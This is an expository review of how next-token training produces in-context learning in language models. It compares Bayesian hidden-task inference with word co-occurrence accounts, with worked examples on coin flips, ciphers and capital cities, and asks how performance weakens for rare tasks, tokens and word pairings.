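# What next-token training teaches language models about tasks, and how this weakens for rare patterns

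## Next-token training, hidden tasks and three kinds of rarity

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Developers train the model by next-token prediction, which means running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives high probability to each token that came next. This procedure doesn't label passages as translation or geography. Yet the trained model can often take a prompt with a few worked examples and produce the right kind of answer for a new case.

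Researchers disagree about how next-token training teaches models to perform tasks, and they disagree most about tasks, words and word pairings that are rare in the training text. Most commercial models then get further training, for example on following instructions. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) conjectured that next-token training shapes a model's basic nature more than this later training does, because it lasts much longer.

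### What the training loss measures

Take the sentence *The capital of France is Paris*, and suppose that each word is one token. By the last step the model has *The capital of France is* and must spread its probability over the whole vocabulary. If it puts 0.9 on *Paris*, its loss at that step is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. With 0.5 on *Paris* the loss is 0.7, and with 0.01 it is 4.6, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. The loss for a whole text adds up these steps:

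$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to that token. The average of this quantity over the training text is the cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy loss has a minimum above zero because even a perfect forecaster could not know whether the next sentence will mention Paris or Lyon. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) write the expected loss as a sum over positions. They show that each position has its own minimum, which the model reaches only when its probabilities match the true ones given all the preceding text. A model that ignores a useful clue early in a document therefore has a higher expected loss at later positions where the clue would have improved its predictions.

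### Why the source of a text matters

One such clue is where the text comes from. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (2026), by Ray, Riechers and Shai of the research group Simplex, illustrates this with the opening *Do not make*. In an instruction manual, the next words might be *contact with the heating element*. In a forum post, they are more likely to be *the same mistake I did*. A model that could not tell manuals from forum posts would have to split its probability between the two continuations and would do badly on both. A model that can tell them apart, for example because a parts list and a voltage rating came before the phrase, can put most of its probability on *contact with the heating element*.

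The same authors reduce the situation to two coins, illustrated here with made-up figures. Coin A lands heads 80 percent of the time and coin B 20 percent. Someone secretly picks one and flips it repeatedly. A forecaster who ignores the earlier flips can do no better than predict fifty-fifty, for an average loss of 0.69 per flip. Knowing which coin is in use would reduce that to 0.50. The forecaster can gradually infer the coin from the flips. Three heads and a tail are sixteen times as likely to come from coin A as from coin B, so the probability of coin A rises from one half to 94 percent, and the best forecast of heads on the next flip becomes 76 percent. If there were only one coin and the forecaster already knew its bias, the earlier flips would carry no information about the next.

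*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) takes this idea to its extreme. Every training sequence comes from a newly invented artificial language that is never reused, so memorising any particular language is useless, and the model can lower its loss only by working out the current one from the tokens so far. In ordinary text, sources, facts and phrases recur, so a model can lower its loss by remembering as well as by inferring. Much of the difficulty in interpreting experiments on real models comes from this mixture.

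A theorist also doesn't have to describe text as coming from a hidden source. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) considers a document that contains the sentence *We went to a nearby bar*, which makes some words more likely even much later in the document. We can describe this as the word *bar* influencing distant words, or we can say that the whole document has an unobserved context, an evening in a bar, on which every word depends. Rival accounts of what language models learn start from this choice, even though it looks like a matter of notation.

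### Tasks in a prompt

A task, in this literature, is a rule that links inputs to outputs. A prompt can call for one without naming it:

*France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Kenya*

The natural next word is *Nairobi*. Each completed pair is a demonstration, and doing the task from such information, with no change to the model's weights, is in-context learning. The prompt doesn't contain the word *capital*. Some theorists treat the task as an unobserved variable that shaped the text, like the choice of coin, and call it a latent task. Each candidate task then has a prior, which is its probability before we see the prompt, and a posterior, which is its probability afterwards. In the coin game, the prior was one half for each coin and the posterior for coin A was 94 percent.

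The short prompt above is ambiguous because Paris, Tokyo and Nairobi are also the largest cities in their countries. "Country to capital" and "country to largest city" fit both demonstrations equally well, so the demonstrations leave the relative probability of the two tasks at its prior value. Adding *Turkey Ankara* favors "country to capital", since the largest city in Turkey is Istanbul. To avoid this ambiguity, Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, included three countries whose capital is not their largest city in every prompt of their test.

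A prior is easiest to see when the prompt contains no evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tested this case with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift was an equally good answer, but all three models favoured some over others. One of Google's Gemma models concentrated on a single shift, and they suggest this may be because the traditional Caesar cipher moves each letter by three. They add that the prior is their summary of the model's behaviour, and that the model need not store a prior or do Bayesian calculations.

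If a model has learned a shortcut for identifying tasks, such preferences could come from the particular mixture of text on which it learned that shortcut. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this amortized inference: the model learns the inference rule once, during training, and reuses it for every later prompt. This can be very efficient on familiar families of tasks, but the rule carries over the assumptions of the training mixture, so it can be fragile elsewhere.

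### Three kinds of rarity

"Rare in the training data" can mean at least three different things, and experiments on one of them do not settle the others.

A whole task can be rare. McCoy and colleagues define the probability of a task as the chance that a randomly chosen sample of text illustrates it. Shifting each letter of *cat* 13 places along the alphabet gives *png*, and shifting each letter 2 places gives *ecv*. The procedures for decoding them differ only in the number of places. But internet forums use the 13-place shift, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and hardly anyone uses the others. McCoy and colleagues estimate that rot-13 is about 60 times as common in internet text as the 2-place shift, and more than 100 times as common as the 12-place shift.

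Counting examples by that definition is hard, because text that teaches capital cities may be a table, a quiz, a travel article or a passing remark, and no search string finds them all. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Larger Models Learn More* by inventing tasks that no existing text contained and inserting them into the training data at rates they chose.

A familiar task can also involve rare tokens. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested models on plain copying in *Illusion or Algorithm?*. Their prompt contains a random sequence of tokens, such as *Category 40 ids node struction*, then filler, then *Category 40 ids node* again, and the correct next token is *struction*. Copying is a very common task because text often repeats itself. The rule is the same for any tokens, so an experimenter can replace common tokens with rare ones without changing it.

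The right measure here is how often each token occurs, which can be counted exactly for models with public training data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports these counts for Pythia, a family of openly released models, over a training corpus of roughly 300 billion tokens. Of the 50,277 entries in the vocabulary, 50,063 occur at least once and the other 214 never occur.

Two words may rarely appear together even when one or both are common. For example, the star Mira lies in the constellation Cetus. *Mira* is also a first name and an everyday Spanish word, so the token itself may be common, and plenty of text places stars in their constellations. But the training data may lack passages containing both *Mira* and *Cetus*, whereas *France* and *Paris* often appear together. Counting either word alone would miss this difference, so Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear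 Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted co-occurrences, the number of times both terms of a fact appeared in the same training sequence. The sequence matters because training cuts long documents into pieces of fixed length, so two names at opposite ends of an article may never reach the model together. Co-occurrence is still only a proxy for how often the text states a fact, since it counts two names appearing together whether or not the text says how they are related.

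In practice, the three kinds of rarity overlap. Text in an unusual cipher consists largely of unusual tokens, whereas *gur*, which is *the* in rot-13, sometimes appears on puzzle forums. A model that fails on the 2-place shift may have had too little practice with the task, the strings, or both. Likewise, a star's obscure name is both a rare token and part of a rare pairing. A low score on rare material is informative only if the experimenter has specified which count was low and held the others roughly constant.

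### Looking inside the model

Scores alone often can't show how a model arrived at an answer, so researchers also examine its internal values. Nearly all current language models process text in a stack of layers, and each layer has a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, at each token position. A probe is a simple model, often a linear regression, that researchers fit to predict some quantity from those vectors. For instance, Ray and colleagues trained a small network on text from two artificial sources, and could then use a linear map to read from its hidden states how strongly the text so far favoured each source.

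Finding information with the probe does not show that the network bases its predictions on it. The probe is a separate model with its own training, and it will pick up any regularity that helps it, including information that has no further effect on the network's output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in hidden states, and they urge care over what its presence can prove. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in networks that count objects in images, a probe could read the count with high accuracy from certain final-layer states that no longer affected the answer. It also reports that middle-layer states could change the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability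 is Not Causality*, studied a language model judging statements true or false. Deleting features that only the probe relied on changed 6 percent of the model's answers, while deleting features that the probe and the model shared changed up to 27 percent.

To test whether a model uses the information in its internal state, researchers have to change that state. The standard method is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another. Suppose one prompt demonstrates capitals, another demonstrates currencies, and both end in *Japan*. The researcher saves the hidden state at the last word of the capitals prompt, then runs the currencies prompt and replaces the corresponding state with the saved one. If the answer changes from *yen* to *Tokyo*, something in that state helps determine which task the model performs. *How to use and interpret activation patching*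 (2024) distinguishes between copying values from an intact run into a corrupted one, which shows which values are enough to restore a behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction, which shows which ones break it. Patching can show that a state affects the answer without showing what information the state carries, so careful studies also test for that information directly.

### The three views

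Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, hold that a model infers the hidden task behind a prompt and then continues as text from that task would. Wibisono and Wang showed that co-occurrence is enough for some prompts, so *Nairobi* can follow *Kenya* simply because the two words often appeared together in the training text. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, argue that the same model recalls tasks it was trained on and can also learn a new mapping from the prompt.

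These views differ on how much of a correct answer the prompt can supply and how much the model must already have learned from its training text. When the demonstrations make the task clear, does a model perform it as well on tokens, pairings or task variants that were rare in its training data as on common ones?

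## The view that models infer a hidden task from the prompt

Given the prompt *Albert Einstein was German*, *Mahatma Gandhi was Indian*, *Marie Curie was*, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, puts its highest probability on *Polish*. Xie and colleagues attribute this to training. Biographies tend to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that recognised early on that a text was a biography could predict the rest of it better. The prompt is an unusual text because biographies don't jump from one person to the next, but a model that recognises the step from name to nationality can still continue it. On this view, the demonstrations narrow down which familiar pattern applies, without teaching the model anything about nationality.

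The coin game gave a reason to expect training to produce this kind of inference, and Riechers and colleagues argue that it applies to any network that predicts mixed sources well, whatever its architecture. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from data compression in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*. Suppose we encode a dataset one item at a time, using a predictor fitted only to the items before it. The total code length is the sum of −log₂ p over the items, where p is the probability the predictor gave each item. This sum is the next-token loss in bits. A predictor that needs fifty examples to predict well produces a longer code than one that needs five, because it makes more poor forecasts first. Simple rules can be learned from fewer examples, so low loss across many different datasets favours a network that extracts simple rules from its context.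 In the paper's experiments, though, such networks could underfit, and they could fail on new kinds of task.

### From documents to a posterior

Xie and colleagues formalize this idea with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model emits tokens as it moves at random between hidden states, and the probabilities of its next move depend only on its current state. These states are part of the assumed source of the text and are unrelated to the hidden states inside a network. In a biography, they might be "naming the person", "giving the nationality" and "giving the occupation". The latent task is a concept θ, which sets the probabilities of moving between states. Each training document uses a single concept throughout, drawn at random from a prior $p(\theta)$.

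The theory assumes that the language model has fitted this distribution perfectly. Its output is then the conditional probability that the distribution implies. Write $S_n$ for the $n$ demonstrations, $x$ for the test input and $y$ for a possible answer. For a finite list of concepts,

$$p(y \mid S_n, x) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid S_n, x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid S_n, x)$$

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the predictions for the answer under each concept, weighting each prediction by the concept's posterior probability.

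Bayes' rule replaces the posterior with the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the prompt under that concept. We can also divide every term by the likelihood under θ\*, the concept that produced the demonstrations, because this changes all answers by the same factor:

$$p(y \mid S_n, x) \;\propto\; \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid S_n, x, \theta)\; \frac{p(S_n, x \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x \mid \theta^*)}\; p(\theta)$$

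The result now depends on the fraction in the middle, which equals one for θ\*. For a rival concept, the fraction can be written as $e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}$, where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. At −0.5, for example, ten demonstrations multiply the weight by 0.007 and twenty multiply it by 0.00005. When this happens to every rival, θ\* alone ends up determining the prediction.

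Whether $r_n$ does settle below zero depends on how much evidence a demonstration carries. If demonstrations were independent under every concept, each would contribute on average minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much worse the rival predicts text from the right concept. It is zero when the two predict identically and positive otherwise. But the model learned from connected documents, and in those *German* is followed by an occupation far more often than by *Mahatma Gandhi*. The seams between demonstrations are therefore unlikely under every concept, and they can happen to look a little less unlikely under the wrong one. Xie and colleagues bound this misleading evidence with the help of a delimiter, such as a line break, that no concept strongly favours. Their distinguishability condition requires the real evidence to be larger:

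$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the expected evidence against the rival from the $k$ tokens of one demonstration. The terms on the right bound the error from starting each demonstration afresh and from the delimiter. If the inequality holds for every rival, the model's most probable answer converges to the correct one as the number of demonstrations grows. Both sides are measured per demonstration, so where the condition fails, adding demonstrations doesn't restore the guarantee, because each new one adds error as well as evidence. Longer demonstrations can restore it. Their input tokens also provide evidence, since *Marie Curie was* already looks like the beginning of a biography.

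Concepts that fail the condition are hard to tell from θ\* because they predict nearly the same text, so mistaking one for θ\* causes only limited error. For example, a model that infers "country to largest city" instead of "country to capital" still answers correctly for Kenya, because Nairobi is both. Under some further assumptions, Xie and colleagues prove that the extra error in such cases falls roughly in proportion to 1/$k$.

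Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, object to assuming a perfect fit, which is difficult to verify for a real model. Their analysis also covers how closely transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, can approximate the distribution of their training text. They still conclude that demonstrations work by concentrating the posterior on the intended task.

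### What rarity costs an ideal reasoner

The prior $p(\theta)$ enters the formula only once, while each new demonstration multiplies the likelihood ratio by another factor. A rare task should therefore be only a little harder to bring out with a prompt than a common one.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 training documents contain a rare task and the rest contain a common one, and that each demonstration in the prompt is four times as likely under the rare task as under the common one. The odds on the rare task start at 1 to 999, and each demonstration multiplies them by four. After five demonstrations they are 1,024 to 999, or about even. The next column repeats the calculation for a task found in 1 in a million documents.

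| Demonstrations | Posterior, prior 1 in 1,000 | Posterior, prior 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.006% |
| 5 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 94% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 51% |
| 12 | 99.99% | 94% |

A task that is a thousand times rarer requires five more demonstrations. In general, reaching even odds takes about $\ln(1/\pi)/\ln r$ demonstrations, where $\pi$ is the prior of the rare task and $r$ is the likelihood ratio. If each demonstration were only 1.2 times as likely under the rare task, reaching even odds would take 38 demonstrations at a prior of 1 in 1,000 and 76 at 1 in a million.

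Riechers and colleagues show that a model's loss on one pattern in context depends on the whole set of patterns in its training data, because the model has to use the prompt to rule out the others. Uncertainty about the task can also rise as demonstrations are added. The reasoner in the table starts out almost certain of the common task and is most uncertain at the fifth demonstration. Jiao and colleagues criticise an earlier Bayesian analysis for implying that demonstrations always reduce ambiguity, which experiments often contradict. They say the error arose because the analysis ignored unequal priors.

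If each demonstration favored the 2-place shift from the previous section by four to one, three would make up for rot-13's roughly 60-fold lead. A worked cipher example is much stronger evidence than that. The pair *cat*, *ecv* is impossible under rot-13, so an ideal reasoner would need only one example. If a model has seen clear demonstrations or has been told the shift, and still decodes the rarer cipher much worse, a low prior on the task can't explain it.

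### Small models trained on invented concepts

Xie and colleagues tested their theory on GINC, an artificial dataset built to match the theory's assumptions. It has five concepts, each a different hidden Markov model, and 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in all. They trained transformers on it, along with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The prompts contained up to 64 demonstrations of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and with their length, as the theory predicts.

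The controls are more informative. With only one concept in the training data, more demonstrations didn't improve accuracy. In-context learning also failed when the training data contained every possible transition between tokens but in random patterns, so exposure to all the token pairs was not enough. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts that were absent from training. An ideal reasoner would fail on these too, because no number of demonstrations can raise the probability of a task whose prior is zero. This view and the mixed one differ on whether real models can nonetheless learn a new mapping from a prompt.

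Results on GINC also show how much the assumption of a perfect fit leaves out. These are the results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens each.

| Model | Loss on held-out text | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 85% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 96% |

Xie and colleagues take the rise from 81 to 85 percent at equal loss as a sign that size helps in ways the loss doesn't measure, though the error margins of the two figures overlap. The LSTM is better evidence that the loss misses differences in how models handle prompts. It predicted ordinary documents very slightly worse than the larger transformers but did far better on prompts. Prompts are unlike training documents, so two models can fit the documents about equally well and still differ on prompts. Rearranging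 the same four demonstrations also changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percent.

The GINC experiment compared common concepts with absent ones but did not test rare ones, because all five concepts in its training data were equally common.

### The geometry of belief

Ray and colleagues worked out what keeping track of several possible sources should look like inside a network, and then looked for it. They start from the two coins. If coin A lands heads with probability $a$ and coin B with probability $b$, the posterior for coin A after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is

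$$P(A \mid h, t) = \frac{\pi_A\, a^h (1-a)^t}{\pi_A\, a^h (1-a)^t + \pi_B\, b^h (1-b)^t}$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the priors. The top line involves coin A alone, and the two coins meet only in the bottom line, which makes the probabilities sum to one. We can picture the belief as a point on a line segment that slides towards one end as the flips accumulate.

Sources of text also have internal states, so a predictor has to track both which source is active and what state it is in. Ray and colleagues used two hidden Markov models as sources, each with three hidden states. Both emit the same three tokens, so no single token reveals the source. A full belief consists of six probabilities, one for each state of each source. Each is the probability that the source is active multiplied by the probability that it is in that state if active. The possible beliefs about one source's three states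 fill a triangle, which shrinks to a point as that source becomes less probable. These triangles stack to form a cone. The theory therefore predicts two cones, one for each source, with the triangle in one growing as the triangle in the other shrinks.

They trained a four-layer transformer on next-token prediction over this mixture and fitted a linear map from its hidden states to the correct beliefs. On contexts not used for fitting, the map recovered the beliefs with an R² of about 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit. The same procedure on an untrained network gave about 0.45. Even random layers carry some information about the preceding tokens, and a regression can turn part of it into a rough estimate of the belief. Training accounts for the rest of the fit, even though its objective contained nothing about sources or beliefs.

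The six probabilities sum to one, so beliefs have five dimensions, while a forecast over three possible tokens has only two. The network therefore keeps distinctions that don't affect its prediction of the next token. An example that Ray and colleagues use for another purpose helps to show why. A source repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and it can start at any point in this cycle. Before any token has arrived, the next one is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This is also true after 1101, because the random bit must come next. But after 1101, a 0 and then a 1 are certain to follow that bit, whereas at the start it isn't certain what will follow the first token. A predictor that merged the two situations would predict the next token just as well but the one after it less well. Riechers and colleagues point out that such merging always raises the loss at some later position, and training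 counts the loss at every position.

This evidence comes from a probe, so it doesn't show that the network uses these beliefs. Ray and colleagues also note that the pattern is clearest when the network starts from small weights, and that other layouts could hold the same information. The two sources were equally common, so this experiment, like GINC, doesn't test what happens when one source is rare.

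### Do real models update like Bayesians?

Both lines of evidence come from small networks and synthetic data. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that Xie and colleagues did not prove their result for arbitrary natural-language prompts. To test this view on large models, researchers need a consequence of Bayesian updating that they can check without knowing the model's prior.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, chose one that applies when the order of the data carries no information, as with flips of one coin or patients in a drug trial. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. For them, a Bayesian predictor must have the martingale property:

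$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

After 50 flips, the forecast for flip 51 must equal the forecast for flip 100. To test this, we can have the model generate flips 51 to 99 many times. We then average its forecasts for flip 100 across the runs. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin. If the average differs from the forecast for flip 51, the model has changed its prediction in response to its own output, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

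Falck and colleagues ran such tests on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. With 50 observed coin flips and 25 made-up ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 made-up flips, violations became more frequent. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on short texts about symptoms and disease. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty also shrank more slowly with added data than it should for a Bayesian predictor. They conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

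They attribute some of the drift to the number of steps. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going off course at each step, it has a 63 percent chance of doing so somewhere in 100 steps. They mostly kept the made-up sequences short for this reason. They also suggest that instruction training may have made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at the coin task than the older GPT-3. If so, we can learn little about next-token training from those failures.

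A more basic reply is that the hidden-task view never required exchangeable predictions. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the source is a hidden Markov model, so order matters and demonstrations are not independent. A perfect Bayesian trained on ordinary text would also give some weight to sources in which a string of zeros and ones has a pattern. So a model can fail the martingale test and still be inferring a hidden source. But with enough freedom in choosing the prior, almost any behaviour would count as Bayesian, because any language model assigns a probability to every sequence and its forecasts are therefore the conditional probabilities of some distribution. Also, after 100 numbers from one bell curve, a reasoner that gave this simple source a reasonable prior should be nearly certain of it.

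Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models violate exchangeability and measure how much this costs them. Suppose the Bayesian forecast for heads is 75 percent, and a model says 70 percent when it reads the flips in one order and 80 percent in another. Averaged over the two orders, its forecast is exactly right. Using either order alone costs about 0.01 bits per flip on average, when even a perfect forecaster would pay 0.81 bits. They prove that this split holds in general:

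$$\text{excess loss of a single order} = \text{excess loss of the averaged forecast} + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

Here the excess loss is averaged over orders and measured against the Bayesian forecast, and $J$ is the loss due to order sensitivity. A model with large order effects can't have a small excess loss.

With 256 examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters came within 0.020 and 0.011 bits of the Bayesian forecast on coin flips, and within 0.039 and 0.022 bits on sequences of four symbols. Any sensible method gives nearly the same answer with that many examples, so small samples are a harder test. After four symbols, a method that uses the observed frequencies almost always gives some symbol a probability of zero. The 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over orders, gave unseen symbols some probability and was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the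 frequency method. It was about as close to a method that adds one to every count as to the Bayesian forecast, but the add-one method is also Bayesian, with a slightly different prior.

The same study traces the order effects to the markers of token position that transformers usually receive. When Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without these markers, the forecasts stopped depending on order, apart from rounding error. The dependence came back with any of four standard kinds of marker. They also used activation patching on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They copied a small part of the hidden state, chosen for its link to the running count of ones, from one run to another. This restored 85 to 88 percent of the difference between two forecasts, while copying random parts of the same size restored none of it. So for this simple task, a large pretrained model uses the running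 count of ones, which is the quantity a Bayesian would need.

This reply rebuts the claim that order effects rule out anything like Bayesian prediction. But it supports the hidden-task view less than it might seem to, because estimating the bias of a coin is very different from identifying "country to capital" among thousands of tasks. Chlon and colleagues also say that their results don't show that transformers compute literal posteriors. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, suggests that the conflicting findings reflect mixed training data and differences in prompting, and that models may behave like Bayesians in some settings but not others.

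Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also asked models directly for their probabilities. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave models the prior and the relevant probabilities in the prompt. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, their stated probabilities soon diverged from the correct posterior. By the end, they put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. Newer models often ranked the right class as most likely but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning switched on, several models came close to the exact posterior. In a harder version that has no exact formula, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well once it could run code.

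Xie and colleagues describe inference that happens within the prediction of a single token, which is different from a model writing out Bayes' rule. The success of reasoning models therefore doesn't confirm the hidden-task view. Nor do the poor answers without reasoning refute it, since a network could weigh sources correctly and still report the weights badly. Xie and colleagues' theorem also guarantees only that a model gets the most probable answer right, which the newer models often did.

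### What the loss can and cannot teach

The ideal reasoner in the worked example starts with the right prior and a separate entry for every task, however rare. A network has to learn both through training. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* warns that a network's predictions can look Bayesian even if gradient training is not itself a form of Bayesian updating.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out which hidden distinctions the loss rewards. Suppose a model sorts the possible states of the world into groups and treats all the states in a group alike. The best it can do is to forecast the average for the group. Its lowest possible loss is then

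$$L^* = H(Y \mid C, W) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\sum_{x} \pi_x \, \mathrm{JS}_x(c)\Big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token $Y$ that remains when we know the context $C$ and the true state $W$. In the second term, $\pi_x$ is the probability of group $x$, and $\mathrm{JS}_x$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the correct forecasts for the group's members lie from their average. The second term is zero only if the members of each group have the same correct forecast in almost every training context. Next-token loss therefore rewards any distinction that changes the next token in some of the training text, including distinctions that matter only many tokens later.

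Next-token training can't teach a model to distinguish two states of the world that lead to the same words in every context, because telling them apart wouldn't improve its predictions. Someone who can see and touch things might still distinguish them. The model also won't learn differences that appear only in contexts missing from its training data, and it can then make errors when users' prompts contain those contexts. PulseAugur's *Paper questions next-token prediction utility in language models* summarises a related argument, that text depends on its writer's intentions, goals and circumstances, and that next-token prediction is useful only where the preceding text contains all the relevant information about them. Retrieving documents or using tools can supply some of the missing information.

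Rare tasks fall between these cases, because learning them lowers the loss, but only slightly. Suppose two tasks always require different tokens at some point in a text, and the rarer task applies in 1 text in 1,000. A model that can't tell which task applies does best by giving the rarer task's token a probability of 0.001, and its average loss at that point is 0.0079. If the rarer task applies in 1 text in a million, the average loss is 0.000015, more than 500 times smaller. Between those two frequencies, the number of demonstrations an ideal reasoner needs to give the rarer task even odds only doubles, from five to ten.

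Dalla Riva shows that if a network is also under pressure to stay simple, it gives up the distinctions with the smallest gain first. The theorem describes the best achievable loss, not the path training takes, and the supporting experiments used a very small transformer and a few books in several languages. But it identifies a step that the worked example took for granted. Dalla Riva also argues that in-context learning doesn't add to the states that a model with fixed weights can tell apart. If training has merged a rare task with a common one, more demonstrations can't separate them.

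## The view that models follow which words occur together

A model might correctly complete *France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Kenya* using only learned associations between words, without representing "country to capital" at all. *Kenya* and *Nairobi* appear together in a great deal of text, and capital cities often appear alongside one another. On the hidden-task view, the model instead identifies the task and then applies it.

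Simple word statistics account for much of what models do with ordinary text. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined the probabilities that more than 1,400 saved versions of language models gave to words in sentences absent from the models' training data. They tried to predict these probabilities from how common each word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context. In the best case, these measures explained 98 percent of the variation. But a model that inferred hidden tasks could produce much the same result, because few words in an ordinary sentence depend on identifying an unusual task.

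Prompts made of demonstrations are a better test. Wibisono and Wang gave Meta's LLaMA 2 six countries with their capitals, followed by a seventh country. When the seventh country's capital was also its largest city, the model ranked the capital first 96 percent of the time. When it wasn't, accuracy fell to 58 percent. For US states, the figures were 84 and 69 percent. An ideal reasoner would have ruled out "country to largest city", because the country prompts always included counterexamples. But large cities appear in more text than small ones, so a model that relied on word statistics would tend to favour them. The result doesn't prove that LLaMA 2 works this way, since it may not have learned some of the less famous capitals.

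### A model with no word order

Wibisono and Wang then showed how far word statistics alone can go. They used the continuous-bag-of-words model, or CBOW, which dates from 2013. It predicts a missing word from the other words in the sentence and ignores their order. It also has no attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer give some earlier tokens more influence than others. Each word has two learned vectors: $u$ for when it is the word to predict, and $v$ for when it is part of the context. After a prompt of $m$ words, the probability of word $k$ is

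$$p(k \mid x_1, \dots, x_m) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} u_k \cdot v_{x_j}\Big)$$

Each product $u_k \cdot v_{x_j}$ is a score for how well the two words go together, and the model averages these scores over the prompt.

To work through an example by hand, we can replace the learned scores with ratios calculated from counts. For each pair of words, we divide the number of sentences containing both by the number expected by chance. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that word-vector models approximately learn the logarithm of this ratio. Averaging the logarithms for a five-word prompt is equivalent to multiplying the five ratios and taking the fifth root. The invented counts below show how many sentences contain both each candidate and each prompt word. The number expected by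 chance is 10 in every case.

| Candidate | France | Paris | Japan | Tokyo | Kenya | Fifth root of the product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 2.00 | 47% |
| shilling | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 80 | 1.15 | 27% |
| Tokyo | 10 | 20 | 80 | 1 | 10 | 1.10 | 26% |

The ratios for *Nairobi* are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 8. Their product is 32, and the fifth root of 32 is 2. *Tokyo* goes with *Japan* as strongly as *Nairobi* goes with *Kenya*, but it scores lower because a sentence seldom contains *Tokyo* twice. Given only *Kenya*, the model would score *Nairobi* and *shilling* equally. The demonstrations raise *Nairobi* above *shilling* because they contain *Paris* and *Tokyo*, and capitals tend to appear with other capitals. If the prompt contained *euro* and *yen* instead, *shilling* could win for the same reason. The model only averages scores, though to an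 observer it would seem to have inferred the task from the demonstrations.

Wibisono and Wang prove that CBOW can select between two tasks in this way if every training sentence contains two pairs of the same kind, such as two countries with their capitals or two countries with their currencies. They also ran simulations in which each sentence had at most one pair, so two capitals never appeared together. Accuracy was about 50 percent when the other words were equally common around capitals and currencies. When some of those words were more common in one kind of sentence, accuracy reached 100 percent with sufficiently long vectors, even though the prompts contained none of these words. Two capitals that never share a sentence can still be linked through other words that appear with both.

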